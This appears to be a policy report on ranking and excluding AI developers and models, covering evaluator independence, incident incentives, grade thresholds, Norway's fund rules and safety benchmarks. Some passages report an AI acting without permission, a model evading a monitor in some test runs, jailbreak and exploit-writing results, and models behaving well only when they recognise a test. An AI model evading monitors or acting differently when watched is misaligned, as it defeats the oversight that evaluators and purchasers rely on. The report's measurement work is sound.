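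Google DeepMind told the institute that it pays outside evaluators for their time, checks their independence beforehand and never makes payment conditional on their conclusions. The institute still judged that payment from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited evaluators' independence. Excluding every paid evaluator would be too strict, because skilled testing is expensive and someone has to fund it. The share of an evaluator's income that comes from the developer matters more than the size of the fee, because an evaluator that depends heavily on one client has much more to lose by annoying it. A $500,000 contract is 2.5% of revenue for an evaluator that earns $20 million a year, but half of revenue for one that earns $1 million.

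Control over publication can matter as much as money. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about their tests of released models, but they need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests. It also has the final say on what its system cards report about their work. METR has published after such a review and said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Google DeepMind publishes its own high-level summaries of outside tests and has the final say over them. A model card therefore gives the developer's account of the evaluator's findings, which deserves less credit than a report by the evaluator.

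The evaluators with the fewest ties to developers don't always publish the most. OpenAI said that CAISI and the UK institute prefer to keep the full findings of some government tests private. Under the suggested scale, such a test scores 0.75 only if its main findings are public.

The terms of access also affect what an evaluator can find. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant safety filters. OpenAI gave some evaluators a version of its model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, but none of those evaluators had continuous access for more than two to three weeks before release. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so the tests could inform the decision to release the model publicly but were too late to protect against risks from the first internal use.

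### Incidents and the incentive to hide them

A list that marks developers down for every incident they report gives them a reason to report fewer. The AI Pluralism Index avoids that penalty, and Mushkani even includes disclosed incidents among the things that can raise a score. The index converts a count, *c*, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = min(1, log(1 + *c*) ÷ log(1 + *r*))

Here *r* is a reference count, set at the 95th percentile for that edition of the index. If *r* is 15, one disclosed incident scores 0.25, three score 0.50, seven score 0.75 and fifteen score 1. Because of the logarithm, each extra incident adds less to the score than the one before.

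Under the formula, a developer's score rises with the number of incidents it discloses, so a developer can score higher either by being more open or by having more accidents. A company that had seven serious failures and disclosed them all would score three times as much as a company that had one and disclosed it. A better measure of openness is the share of a developer's known incidents that it disclosed and explained itself. Both companies would score 100% on that measure, while a company would score zero if a newspaper had revealed its only known incident.

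Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute consider both incidents and developers' responses to them. They held against Meta a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and they credited Alibaba Cloud with having "properly addressed" an incident in which its AI acted without permission. A purchaser needs to know about the harm itself as well as how well the developer reported it.

The institute's approach could discourage reporting, but a separate criterion rewards companies for telling governments and other developers about serious incidents. If reviewers weighted criteria equally within each domain, the incident criterion would make up about 1.9% of the total score and the reporting criterion about 1.7%, so the reward for reporting could offset most of the penalty. However, a company can't count on that offset because reviewers choose their own weights.

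Penalising developers for incidents is most likely to discourage reports of near misses and internal incidents that only the developer knows about. Court cases and press investigations become public whether or not the company cooperates, so penalising a company for them gives it little more reason to be secretive. A list-maker can count serious harm against a developer no matter who revealed it, and never penalise a near miss that the developer volunteers. A purchaser who rejected every developer that had ever reported an incident would be buying from the most secretive developers as well as the safest.

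Developers face similar incentives when deciding whether to admit that they lack a practice. Z.ai told the institute that it had not commissioned independent testing of its model before release. The company got an F for risk assessment, the same grade as three companies that didn't answer the survey. An F may be the right grade for a company that commissions no independent testing, but the list should show that Z.ai answered the question.

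### Writing for the score

Raters tell developers how to score better. SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement for each of its scores. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) describes the Future of Life Institute's recommendations to companies as advice on improving both their practices and their scores. A developer could copy such suggestions into its next framework without changing anything else.

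The Transparency Index has already prompted new disclosures. In its 2024 edition, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half their points from information they had not previously published, according to Wan and colleagues. Some companies also set up internal processes for preparing their reports. Several earned credit by explaining that they used no human labour to create training data, which was easy to disclose but still useful.

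AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. This is weak evidence that the company disclosed the figures to raise its score, because a company interested only in its score would probably have kept publishing them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. The pattern fits that explanation, but large companies with similar products and legal worries might make similar disclosures even if nobody ranked them.

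None of this shows that a developer has written an empty safety promise to gain points. Stelling and colleagues only raise the possibility that public assessment encourages promises made mainly for reputation. Mushkani warns that companies could game the AI Pluralism Index by publishing documents without following them, which is partly why the index gives extra credit for outside audits. The timing of revisions is little help in detecting such promises, because several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe and may have been writing for regulators.

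A list-maker can look for new wording in a developer's framework that closely follows a rater's suggestion, then check whether the next system card shows the developer doing what the framework says. If a developer promises outside testing in March and releases a model in June without mentioning an outside tester, the promise should receive no credit on a criterion about practice.

Public scoring can also improve what developers do. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. When one company commits to a measure, it is also harder for others to call that measure impractical. Staff and journalists can hold a company to a promise even if it was made for the sake of a score. For example, critics could say that xAI had broken its word over Grok 4 only because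 the company had made a written commitment.

Scoring is easiest to justify when the aim is openness, because a company that publishes its energy use to gain a point has become more open, whatever its motive. Adding a paragraph about outside testing does not mean that any testing has been done, so evidence of improvement has to come from the company's later conduct.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the company had carried out more internal and external evaluations. The index's public scoring may have contributed to the extra testing, but Meta had also changed its AI leadership and faced new legal duties, so its rise doesn't show how much effect the scoring had.

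## Setting the threshold for exclusion

A fund or purchaser with a set of scores still has to decide how low a developer must score to be excluded. Depending on the rule, a user of the summer 2026 AI Safety Index could exclude between two and all nine of its companies.

### A fixed standard or a share of the field

One option is to exclude a share of the field, such as the worst quarter. A fund then knows roughly how many holdings it will give up, but whether it excludes a company depends on how the others do. A quarter of the nine companies is 2.25, so a fund that rounds down would exclude two, Mistral and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in the summer 2026 edition of the index although it had no model in the top ten, so a later edition could leave it out. If that happened and nothing else changed, the worst quarter of the remaining eight would be Mistral and xAI, and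 the fund would exclude xAI because a weaker company had left the index. The fund would also keep excluding two companies no matter how much they all improved.

A fixed standard, such as a score of at least 0.70, avoids both problems, but it can be too strict or too lenient for the companies available. The institute considers even the strongest companies far from adequate, and a purchaser who required a B- (2.7) would have no suppliers. A purchaser who required a C (2.0) would have three suppliers, and Google DeepMind would qualify by 0.01 points. A fixed standard is still the better choice for an exclusion list, because a developer can see what it has to do to pass.

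Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue, has long experience with fixed standards. Norway suspended its exclusion process in November 2025, but the earlier rules are still a useful model. Under the Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2022), the fund could exclude a mining company or power producer that met any one of four conditions:

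- It got 30% or more of its income from thermal coal.
- It based 30% or more of its operations on thermal coal.
- It extracted more than 20 million tonnes of thermal coal a year.
- It could generate more than 10,000 MW of electricity from thermal coal.

Norway introduced a 30% limit in 2016 and added the fixed amounts in 2019. According to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the fund could then exclude a company whose coal business was large but made up less than 30% of its total business. A list of AI developers would have a similar gap if it were based only on the share of each developer's models that had system cards. A developer with twenty models could publish nothing about the most capable one and still reach 95%.

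### Averages and minimum requirements

Because the AI Safety Index averages six domain scores, a company can make up for weakness in one domain with strength in another. To average 0.70, a company needs domain scores that add up to 4.2. A company could score 4.6 with a C+ (2.3) in both governance and information sharing, even if it scored zero in the other four domains. A purchaser who relied on the average would accept this supplier although it had done nothing to assess the risks of its models.

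A minimum requirement prevents this, because a company has to meet it regardless of its other scores. The table shows how the nine companies fare under several rules of both kinds.

| Exclude a company if it has... | Companies excluded | Companies left |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two lowest scores | DeepSeek, Mistral | 7 |
| An overall F | xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 6 |
| An F in risk assessment | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | 5 |
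| No published safety framework | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | 5 |
| An overall F or no published safety framework | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 4 |
| An F in any domain | Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 3 |
| An overall score below 2.0 | Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 3 |
| An overall grade below B- | All nine | 0 |

DeepSeek and Mistral fail under every rule, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fail only under the last. The choice of rule therefore matters most for Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI. For example, a purchaser that refuses any company with an overall F excludes xAI but not Z.ai, while one that refuses any company with an F in risk assessment does the reverse.

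Excluding companies with an F in any of the six domains removes the same six of these nine companies as excluding those with an F in existential safety alone. For Meta, that was the only F. A fund that worries about losing control of future AI might deliberately exclude companies for failing this domain, but a hospital that wants software to summarise patient records has less reason to reject Meta because of it.

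Norway's fund used strict requirements for products and more flexible ones for conduct. It could not invest in companies that made tobacco, recreational cannabis or certain weapons, such as nuclear weapons and cluster munitions, however well they behaved otherwise. It could exclude a company for conduct if there was an "unacceptable risk" that the company was responsible for, or would contribute to, violations such as human rights abuses or gross corruption. This required judgement about how serious the violation was, how closely the company was involved and how likely it was to happen again.

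An AI list-maker can divide criteria in much the same way, setting minimum requirements for facts and scores for quality. A purchaser can reasonably refuse to buy a model if its developer has not published a system card for it, since publication is a matter of fact. Factual requirements still need definitions. In 2017 the Council on Ethics, which investigated companies for the Norwegian fund, had to engage a nuclear weapons expert to advise on which parts of a weapon counted as key components. A list-maker who requires a safety framework will have to decide whether a two-page statement of principles is enough.

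It also helps to check that at least one developer can meet a requirement. None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on its assessed flagship model, so a purchaser who required such a trial could not buy from any of them. A campaign group could still use that requirement to press the industry for change.

### How rounding changes who fails

Whether a company gets an F depends on the reviewers' judgments and on how the institute converts scores into letters. The institute seems to round down, so xAI's 0.65 is an F rather than a D-, which requires 0.7. The last column below is recalculated from the published scores and does not show grades the institute awarded.

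| Company | Score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding to the nearest grade would change six of the nine letters and leave Mistral with the only F. Another 0.02 points would raise Mistral to a D-, because the midpoint between an F (0) and a D- (0.7) is 0.35.

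The institute's report does not state a rounding rule, but it calls the letter values "grade boundaries", which suggests rounding down. The results table lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, but one sentence in the report lists it as a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would explain the C+, but it would also make Anthropic's 2.66 a B-, and the same sentence lists that score as a C+. The C+ for OpenAI is therefore probably a slip.

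Rounding could also determine whether Meta passes a rule against an F in any domain. If the institute rounds domain scores down too, Meta's score for existential safety could be from 0 to just under 0.7. If it is 0.35 or above, rounding to the nearest grade would give Meta a D-, and it would pass. The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, so a user can't check how close Meta's score is to a D-.

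A user can avoid the problem for overall scores by writing the threshold as a number, such as "below 0.70", because the institute could change the meaning of "an F" between editions.

### The chance of error near the threshold

xAI missed 0.70 by 0.05 points, and a different panel of equally qualified reviewers might have put it above the line. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary from one such panel to another. Outsiders can't calculate it for the AI Safety Index because the reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so the figures below assume a standard error of 0.15.

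That would be about right if five reviewers graded each domain, their grades for a company had a standard deviation of 0.8 (nearly a full letter), and their errors were unrelated. The standard error would then be 0.8 ÷ √30, or about 0.15. It would be larger if a reviewer who was strict in one domain tended to be strict in the others.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the first step is to express xAI's distance from the threshold in standard errors:

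z = (0.70 − 0.65) ÷ 0.15 = 0.33

If the error is normally distributed, it would exceed xAI's distance below the line, in the direction that would help xAI, about 37% of the time. A fund that excluded xAI with no other information about the company would therefore have roughly a 37% chance of excluding a company that belonged above the line. That chance is much lower for companies further from the line.

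| Company | Score | Side of the 0.70 threshold | Chance that it belongs on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | Above | Less than 0.1% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Above | 12% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Above | 13% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Below | 37% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Below | 6% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Below | Less than 1% |

A list-maker can review companies whose scores fall within a middle band before deciding whether to exclude them, rather than use a single cutoff. The band's width depends on the highest chance of error the list-maker will accept without a review. A 10% chance corresponds to 1.28 standard errors, so with a standard error of 0.15, the band extends 1.28 × 0.15 = 0.19 points on either side of 0.70.

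| Highest accepted chance of error | Review band | Companies to review | Excluded without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.57 to 0.83 | xAI | DeepSeek, Mistral |
| 10% | 0.51 to 0.89 | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI | DeepSeek, Mistral |
| 5% | 0.45 to 0.95 | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek | Mistral |

The 10% band is a sensible starting point here, since even a small team can review three companies. But its width depends on the assumed standard error. If the true standard error were 0.30, the band would run from 0.32 to 1.08 and include all five of the lowest scorers, so the fund could not exclude any company without a review. The band also doesn't account for mistakes that affect the whole panel, such as evidence that the institute failed to find.

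The threshold also depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm the purchaser. On the figures above, xAI has a 63% chance of belonging below the line and a 37% chance of belonging above it. Excluding it makes sense unless a wrongful exclusion would do more than 1.7 times as much harm as a wrongful acceptance (63 ÷ 37), which might be true for a purchaser with no good alternative. A purchaser that expects a wrongful acceptance to do eight times as much harm as a wrongful exclusion would do better to exclude Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as well.

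Errors become more likely when a list has several minimum requirements based on graded judgements. Suppose a company deserves exactly 1.0, a D, in all six domains. If its average has a standard error of 0.15 and errors are unrelated across domains, each domain score has a standard error of about 0.37. The company has a 21% chance of scoring below 0.7 in a given domain and a 75% chance of doing so in at least one, but only about a 2% chance of averaging below 0.7. A list-maker who wants minimum requirements should therefore set only a few and base them on facts where possible.

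### What to do with companies under review

Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the Norwegian fund, could place a company in a middle category called observation if it was unclear whether there were grounds for exclusion or how the company would develop. The Council on Ethics normally sends the bank its first report on such a company within two years, after letting the company comment on a draft.

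From 2015 to 2025, the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's recommendation and placed 23 under observation. It ended observation for twelve companies in that period. Two were excluded, and the other ten came off the observation list because the Council no longer considered the risk unacceptable. Observation therefore didn't lead to exclusion for most of these companies, though these figures don't show that it caused them to improve. The Council had recommended excluding seven of the 23 companies, but the bank chose the milder option of observation.

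The bank normally set observation periods at four years, which is too long for AI developers because they may replace their models several times before it ends. An AI list-maker could set a deadline at the next edition of the index, about six months away. During the review, two people who haven't seen the original grade could score the evidence again, and the list-maker could ask the company for missing documents. The list-maker should also tell buyers what they may do in the meantime, such as continue existing contracts but not sign new ones.

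### Notice, reasons and reply

Before the Council recommended excluding a company, it had to investigate the case thoroughly, tell the company early what might count against it, and let it respond. In conduct cases, it also had to send the company a draft of its recommendation for comment. The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases between 2015 and 2025 and contacted an average of about 60 companies a year. A list of nine AI developers would require far less work.

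The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies before the panel graded them, and it gives an email address for corrections. But its published method has no step at which companies see their draft grades. A fund that excludes companies based on those grades should therefore contact the companies itself. The Transparency Index team gave companies a week for an initial response to provisional scores. A month seems fairer when a company could lose business.

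A notice to xAI, for example, would give the exclusion threshold of 0.70, xAI's score of 0.65 and the evidence cutoff date of 3 June 2026. It would also list the main findings against the company, such as the lack of a procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a release decision. xAI could reply with a document that the institute had missed or evidence of a change since June.

The notice should also explain how close xAI is to passing. Another 0.3 points in one domain would be enough, because it would raise the overall score by 0.05 (0.3 ÷ 6). Answering the institute's survey might also have been enough, since that could be worth up to about 0.07 points overall. A fund should look closely at such a case before excluding the company.

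In Norway, the Council investigated and made recommendations, and the bank decided. An AI list-maker could likewise have someone other than the original scorer decide on exclusions. The bank also had to consider whether it could reduce the risk by using its rights as a shareholder instead of excluding the company. Similarly, a purchaser can make a contract conditional on an outside test of the model.

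The bank kept a public list of the companies it had excluded or placed under observation. When it announced a decision, the Council published its recommendation with the reasons, and the bank had to explain itself if it did not follow the advice. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* describes these documents, which drew on months or years of investigation, as a unique source of information for the public and other investors. An AI exclusion list should also publish its reasons, so that buyers with different concerns can judge whether those reasons apply to them.

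### The route back

The bank can readmit a company to the Norwegian fund as soon as the grounds for its exclusion have gone, so exclusions have no fixed length. Each year the Council reviews every company excluded on its recommendation. A company can also ask for a reassessment at any time by sending new information, and the Council gives its reasons if it decides against readmission. Twenty companies had their exclusions revoked between 2015 and 2025.

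The company has to show that it has removed the grounds for exclusion or improved enough in practice. Strategies and plans are not enough, because the Council has found that companies don't always carry them out. It asks for more concrete evidence, such as risk assessments, whistleblowing reports and proof that measures are in place. An AI developer excluded for releasing a model without outside testing should likewise have to show a completed test, not just promise one in its framework.

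Ending the activity that led to exclusion isn't always enough for readmission either. The Council gives the example of a company excluded after a serious accident at one plant. Closing that plant would not make the company's other plants safe. Similarly, a developer that withdraws an untested model may release the next one untested, so a list-maker should also look at the developer's general process. If the Council finds different grounds for keeping a company out, the company gets a chance to comment on those too. Without that safeguard, a list-maker could keep a company out indefinitely by changing its reasons.

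### When the rule reaches a large company

Norway suspended its process after the rules came close to affecting some of its wealth fund's biggest holdings. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) reports that the fund could have been forced to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies because of their links with Israel's war in Gaza. The US government had also protested against the fund's sale of its shares in Caterpillar, but the Norwegian government denied that it paused the process for fear of upsetting the United States.

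The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) kept the exclusion criteria, the public list and the process for readmitting companies, but suspended the Council on Ethics' power to recommend new exclusions. The Council now sends Norges Bank risk assessments that neither body publishes. According to MyJoyOnline, the fund made no ethical divestments between the suspension and October 2026.

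That month, a government-appointed committee proposed that the bank should normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The Council would still assess risks but no longer recommend what to do about them, and the fund would keep publishing its exclusions and the reasons for them, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports that the Council's chair threatened to resign if the government adopted the proposals. He argued that the old arrangement had made decisions consistent and predictable and helped keep politics out of them.

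The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, pointed out that ten companies, mostly American technology companies, made up more than 20% of the value of the fund's shares, so a single exclusion could have much larger consequences than before. An investor screening AI developers has the same problem, because some of the biggest developers are also among the biggest companies in the market. The investor should work out the cost of excluding each one before adopting a threshold. If it would never sell Microsoft or Amazon, it should write that exception into the rule from the start, so that smaller developers know they face a stricter standard.

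## Listing models instead of developers

A rule that excludes a company also excludes every model it sells. A purchaser who refuses Alibaba Cloud because of its D- in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index also refuses Qwen3.6 Max Preview. According to the Future of Life Institute, that model scored highest of eight flagship models on HELM Safety, a public benchmark, in May 2026. Much of the D- concerns the company's conduct, such as its lack of a safety framework. This conduct is poor evidence of how Qwen responds to a dangerous request, though it may be a good reason to avoid Alibaba.

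Company grades and model scores can move in opposite directions. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Z.ai's overall grade fell from D to D-, and xAI's and DeepSeek's fell from D to F. But their newer models did much better on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Between November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025) and May 2026, scores rose from 0.55 for Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air to 0.94 for GLM 5.1, from 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to 0.77 for Grok 4.3, and from 0.48 for DeepSeek's R1 to 0.78 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Part of Z.ai's gain may be because GLM-4.5-Air is a lighter model and GLM 5.1 is a flagship.

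### One company, several models

Some lists already grade individual models. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* grades 17 models on criteria such as human rights and historical accuracy. Its preliminary results give Claude Sonnet 4.6 an A (81) and Claude Opus 4.6 a B (79). The letters make a small difference look larger, but a single grade for Anthropic would not show it at all.

A developer can even release the same weights as two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that the two have identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos 5.1 and offers direct access to it only to vetted customers.

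A list with one row for "Claude 5.1" would be badly wrong about the cyber ability of either Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. When a Fable 5.1 user asks for help with hacking, a probe of the model's internal activity flags the request and a second model helps decide whether to block it. If the request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic therefore puts Fable 5.1's cyber ability at about the level of Opus 4.8 and publishes no separate cyber results for it. Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test using flaws in the Firefox browser.

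Product names can also obscure which model a purchaser is using. All Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a code-scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.1, so a purchaser may be using Mythos even if the contract doesn't name it.

Some findings about one model do apply to another. Anthropic inferred the alignment of an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from tests of Mythos 5 alone, because both used the same underlying model. That inference is reasonable for general tendencies such as lying, but not for requests that another model answers.

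A developer can also change a model's safeguards without changing its name, so a list entry can be out of date within a week. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. The blogger thezvi records in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours. Anthropic then revised the system card to describe a safeguard that switches to an Opus model.

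DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anyone who runs a copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests, or add filters that the original lacks. GLM 5.1's benchmark scores therefore apply only to the copy the testers ran, so a hospital whose contractor has fine-tuned the model needs new tests.

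One advantage of running a private copy is that its weights stay the same until the purchaser changes them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that a hosted product can keep its name while the provider changes the weights, filters, tools or system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message).

### What an entry has to fix

An entry for a model needs five details, because a change in any of them can change the result.

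| Detail | What to record | Example of the difference it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact identifier of the model or weights file | Grok 4 scored 0.40 on AIR-Bench and Grok 4.3 scored 0.77 |
| Access route | App, API, cloud service, private server or a product built on the model | Safety instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests |
| Safeguards | Filters, blocked topics and any fallback model | Fable 5.1 hands flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 |
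| Settings | System prompt, reasoning mode, tools and number of attempts | Mythos 5.1 evaded a monitor in 22% of runs with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on |
| Date | When the test took place and when the developer last revised its documents | Anthropic changed a Fable 5 safeguard within 48 hours of launch |

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend a similar record that also notes whether anyone has reproduced the result since the provider's last update. When the provider of a closed model doesn't disclose these details, Ulurmak and Kurban advise making a narrower claim instead of guessing. For example, a list-maker who doesn't know which filters were on can report what the API returned on a given day, but not how the model behaves without filters.

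### What the tests feed in and how they score it

**System cards** report many tests that use different methods. In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 crashes from version 147 of the browser and asked it to turn one into an exploit that could read and copy a secret. Anthropic ran five trials for each of 50 crash categories. A trial scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for control of a processor register and 1 for a working exploit. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 98.0% of trials, Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 52.4%. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so these figures don't measure how often the models could break into an ordinary user's browser.

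How a test is scored matters as much as the task. In ExploitGym, another cyber test in the same card, the model being tested also serves as the judge of whether it exploited the intended flaw. A purchaser should put less weight on that result than on one from a mechanical check.

**HELM Safety** scores models from 0 to 1 by averaging their results on five tests. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced it because developers were publishing fairly standard results for capabilities but not for safety. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain harmful requests, and a third test reuses hostile prompts from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a model can lose points by refusing too much. BBQ tests for social bias, and its answers must match the correct option exactly. Two AI judges, GPT-4o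 and Llama 3.1 405B, rate the answers to the other four tests.

**AIR-Bench** contains 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. A model's score is the share of prompts it appropriately refuses. Every prompt asks for something a model should refuse, so a useless model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

The table gives results from May 2026 for the eight flagship models that have scores. The last column comes from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and covers virology questions that experts judged too hazardous to answer. The measure is labeled "refusal" on the dashboard, but lower figures count as better, so the figures appear to be the share of questions each model answered.

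| Model | Company's overall grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | D- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | 0.96 | 0.86 | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 43.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | D- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | F | 0.80 | 0.78 | 100% |
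| Mistral Large (2512) | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 100% |

HELM Safety scores are useful for identifying a weak model but not for choosing among the best. The top three models score within 0.02 of each other, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98.

GLM 5.1 leads on AIR-Bench but has the lowest scores of the eight on XSTest (0.46) and SimpleSafetyTests. Refusing too readily could explain the XSTest score but not the SimpleSafetyTests score, because refusing is usually right on that test. A purchaser would have to read some of its answers to find out what went wrong.

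**AILuminate**, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives AI systems prompts from 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation. It assigns each system one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based on how well the system resists the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large received "Very Good" when tested with external filters, and Phi 4 received the same grade without them. Stanford HAI warns that results with and without filters aren't comparable. Purchasers can now choose from much newer models.

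A second AILuminate test repeats the first with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Nearly every system scored lower, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons identified the systems only by number, so the results can't be added to any entry on a list.

**Government institutes** also test models. Stanford HAI lists operational institutes in the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and notes that their goals differ. There is no single government score, so an entry has to take the task, the judge and the scoring from the institute's own report. When an institute keeps its findings private, as the US and UK institutes sometimes prefer, the entry can record only that the test took place.

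### Different procedures in one column

Ulurmak and Kurban's comparison shows how hard it is to combine such evidence. They collected publicly available figures on ten models and converted them to a common 0-to-1 scale for seven indicators: capability, resistance to one attack, resistance to 100 attacks, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), privacy, transparency and auditability. They estimated 13 of the 70 values. They play down any ranking of the models and state that putting scores on one scale does not make the test procedures equivalent.

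A separate table in their study classifies the source of each value and lists 27 as estimated. They describe the two classifications as distinct, but a reader who sees only the scores could easily think the evidence is firmer than it is. The problem is worst for repeated attacks.

| Model | Resistance to one attack | Resistance to 100 attacks | Source of the 100-attack value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.84 | 0.52 | Estimated |
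| Mistral Large 3 | 0.86 | 0.48 | Estimated |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Estimated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.37 | Reported |
| Gemini 3 | 0.94 | 0.35 | Estimated |
| Grok 4 | 0.80 (estimated) | 0.22 | Estimated |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.74 (estimated) | 0.22 | Estimated |
| Kimi K2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Estimated |
| Phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.18 | Estimated |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.72 (estimated) | 0.15 | Reported |

Llama 4 seems to resist repeated attacks better than Claude Opus 4.5, but its value is an estimate and Claude's is a published result. A list-maker can't calculate resistance to repeated attacks from a single-attempt result. If each attack on Claude had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of resisting all 100 would be 0.95^100, or 0.6%, but the published figure is 37%. Ulurmak and Kurban advise treating resistance to repeated attacks as unknown when a developer has published only the single-attempt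 result.

A score that combines behaviour with disclosure can also overstate how differently models behave. Gemini 3 averages 0.695 on the four behavioural indicators and Mistral Large 3 averages 0.655, a gap of 0.04. Adding transparency and auditability widens the gap to 0.14. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend reporting capability, behaviour and disclosure separately.

Even tests with the same name can differ. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM sends HarmBench's requests to the model directly, whereas the original test disguises them with 16 attack methods and uses a different judge. Mistral Large's 0.47 on HELM's version therefore came from undisguised requests. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* reports that HELM also runs that test without a system prompt, while the original used two.

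Missing results can also distort a single leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, probably because the exact-match scoring failed to recognize its answers, since even random guessing would get some right. Its published HELM average of 0.87 leaves out BBQ, while Mistral Large's average of 0.67 includes a BBQ score of 0.14. Gemini leads by 0.70 to 0.67 if both averages include BBQ, and by 0.87 to about 0.80 if neither does. Most of the published 0.20 gap therefore comes from excluding BBQ from Gemini's average but not Mistral's. Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 also looks wrong, because its four category scores range from 0.81 to 0.85.

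The remedy is to test every model the same way. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes such a test of four leading models, which ranked them by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Cost is a good measure because it accounts for attackers who keep trying.

### Models that recognise a test

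If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its score won't apply to ordinary use. Researchers look for this by comparing how a model behaves when the situation suggests that someone is monitoring it and when it suggests that nobody is. A difference could also arise because the model understood the two prompts differently or the judge made a mistake. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want any claim about test recognition to include the exact conditions and scoring.

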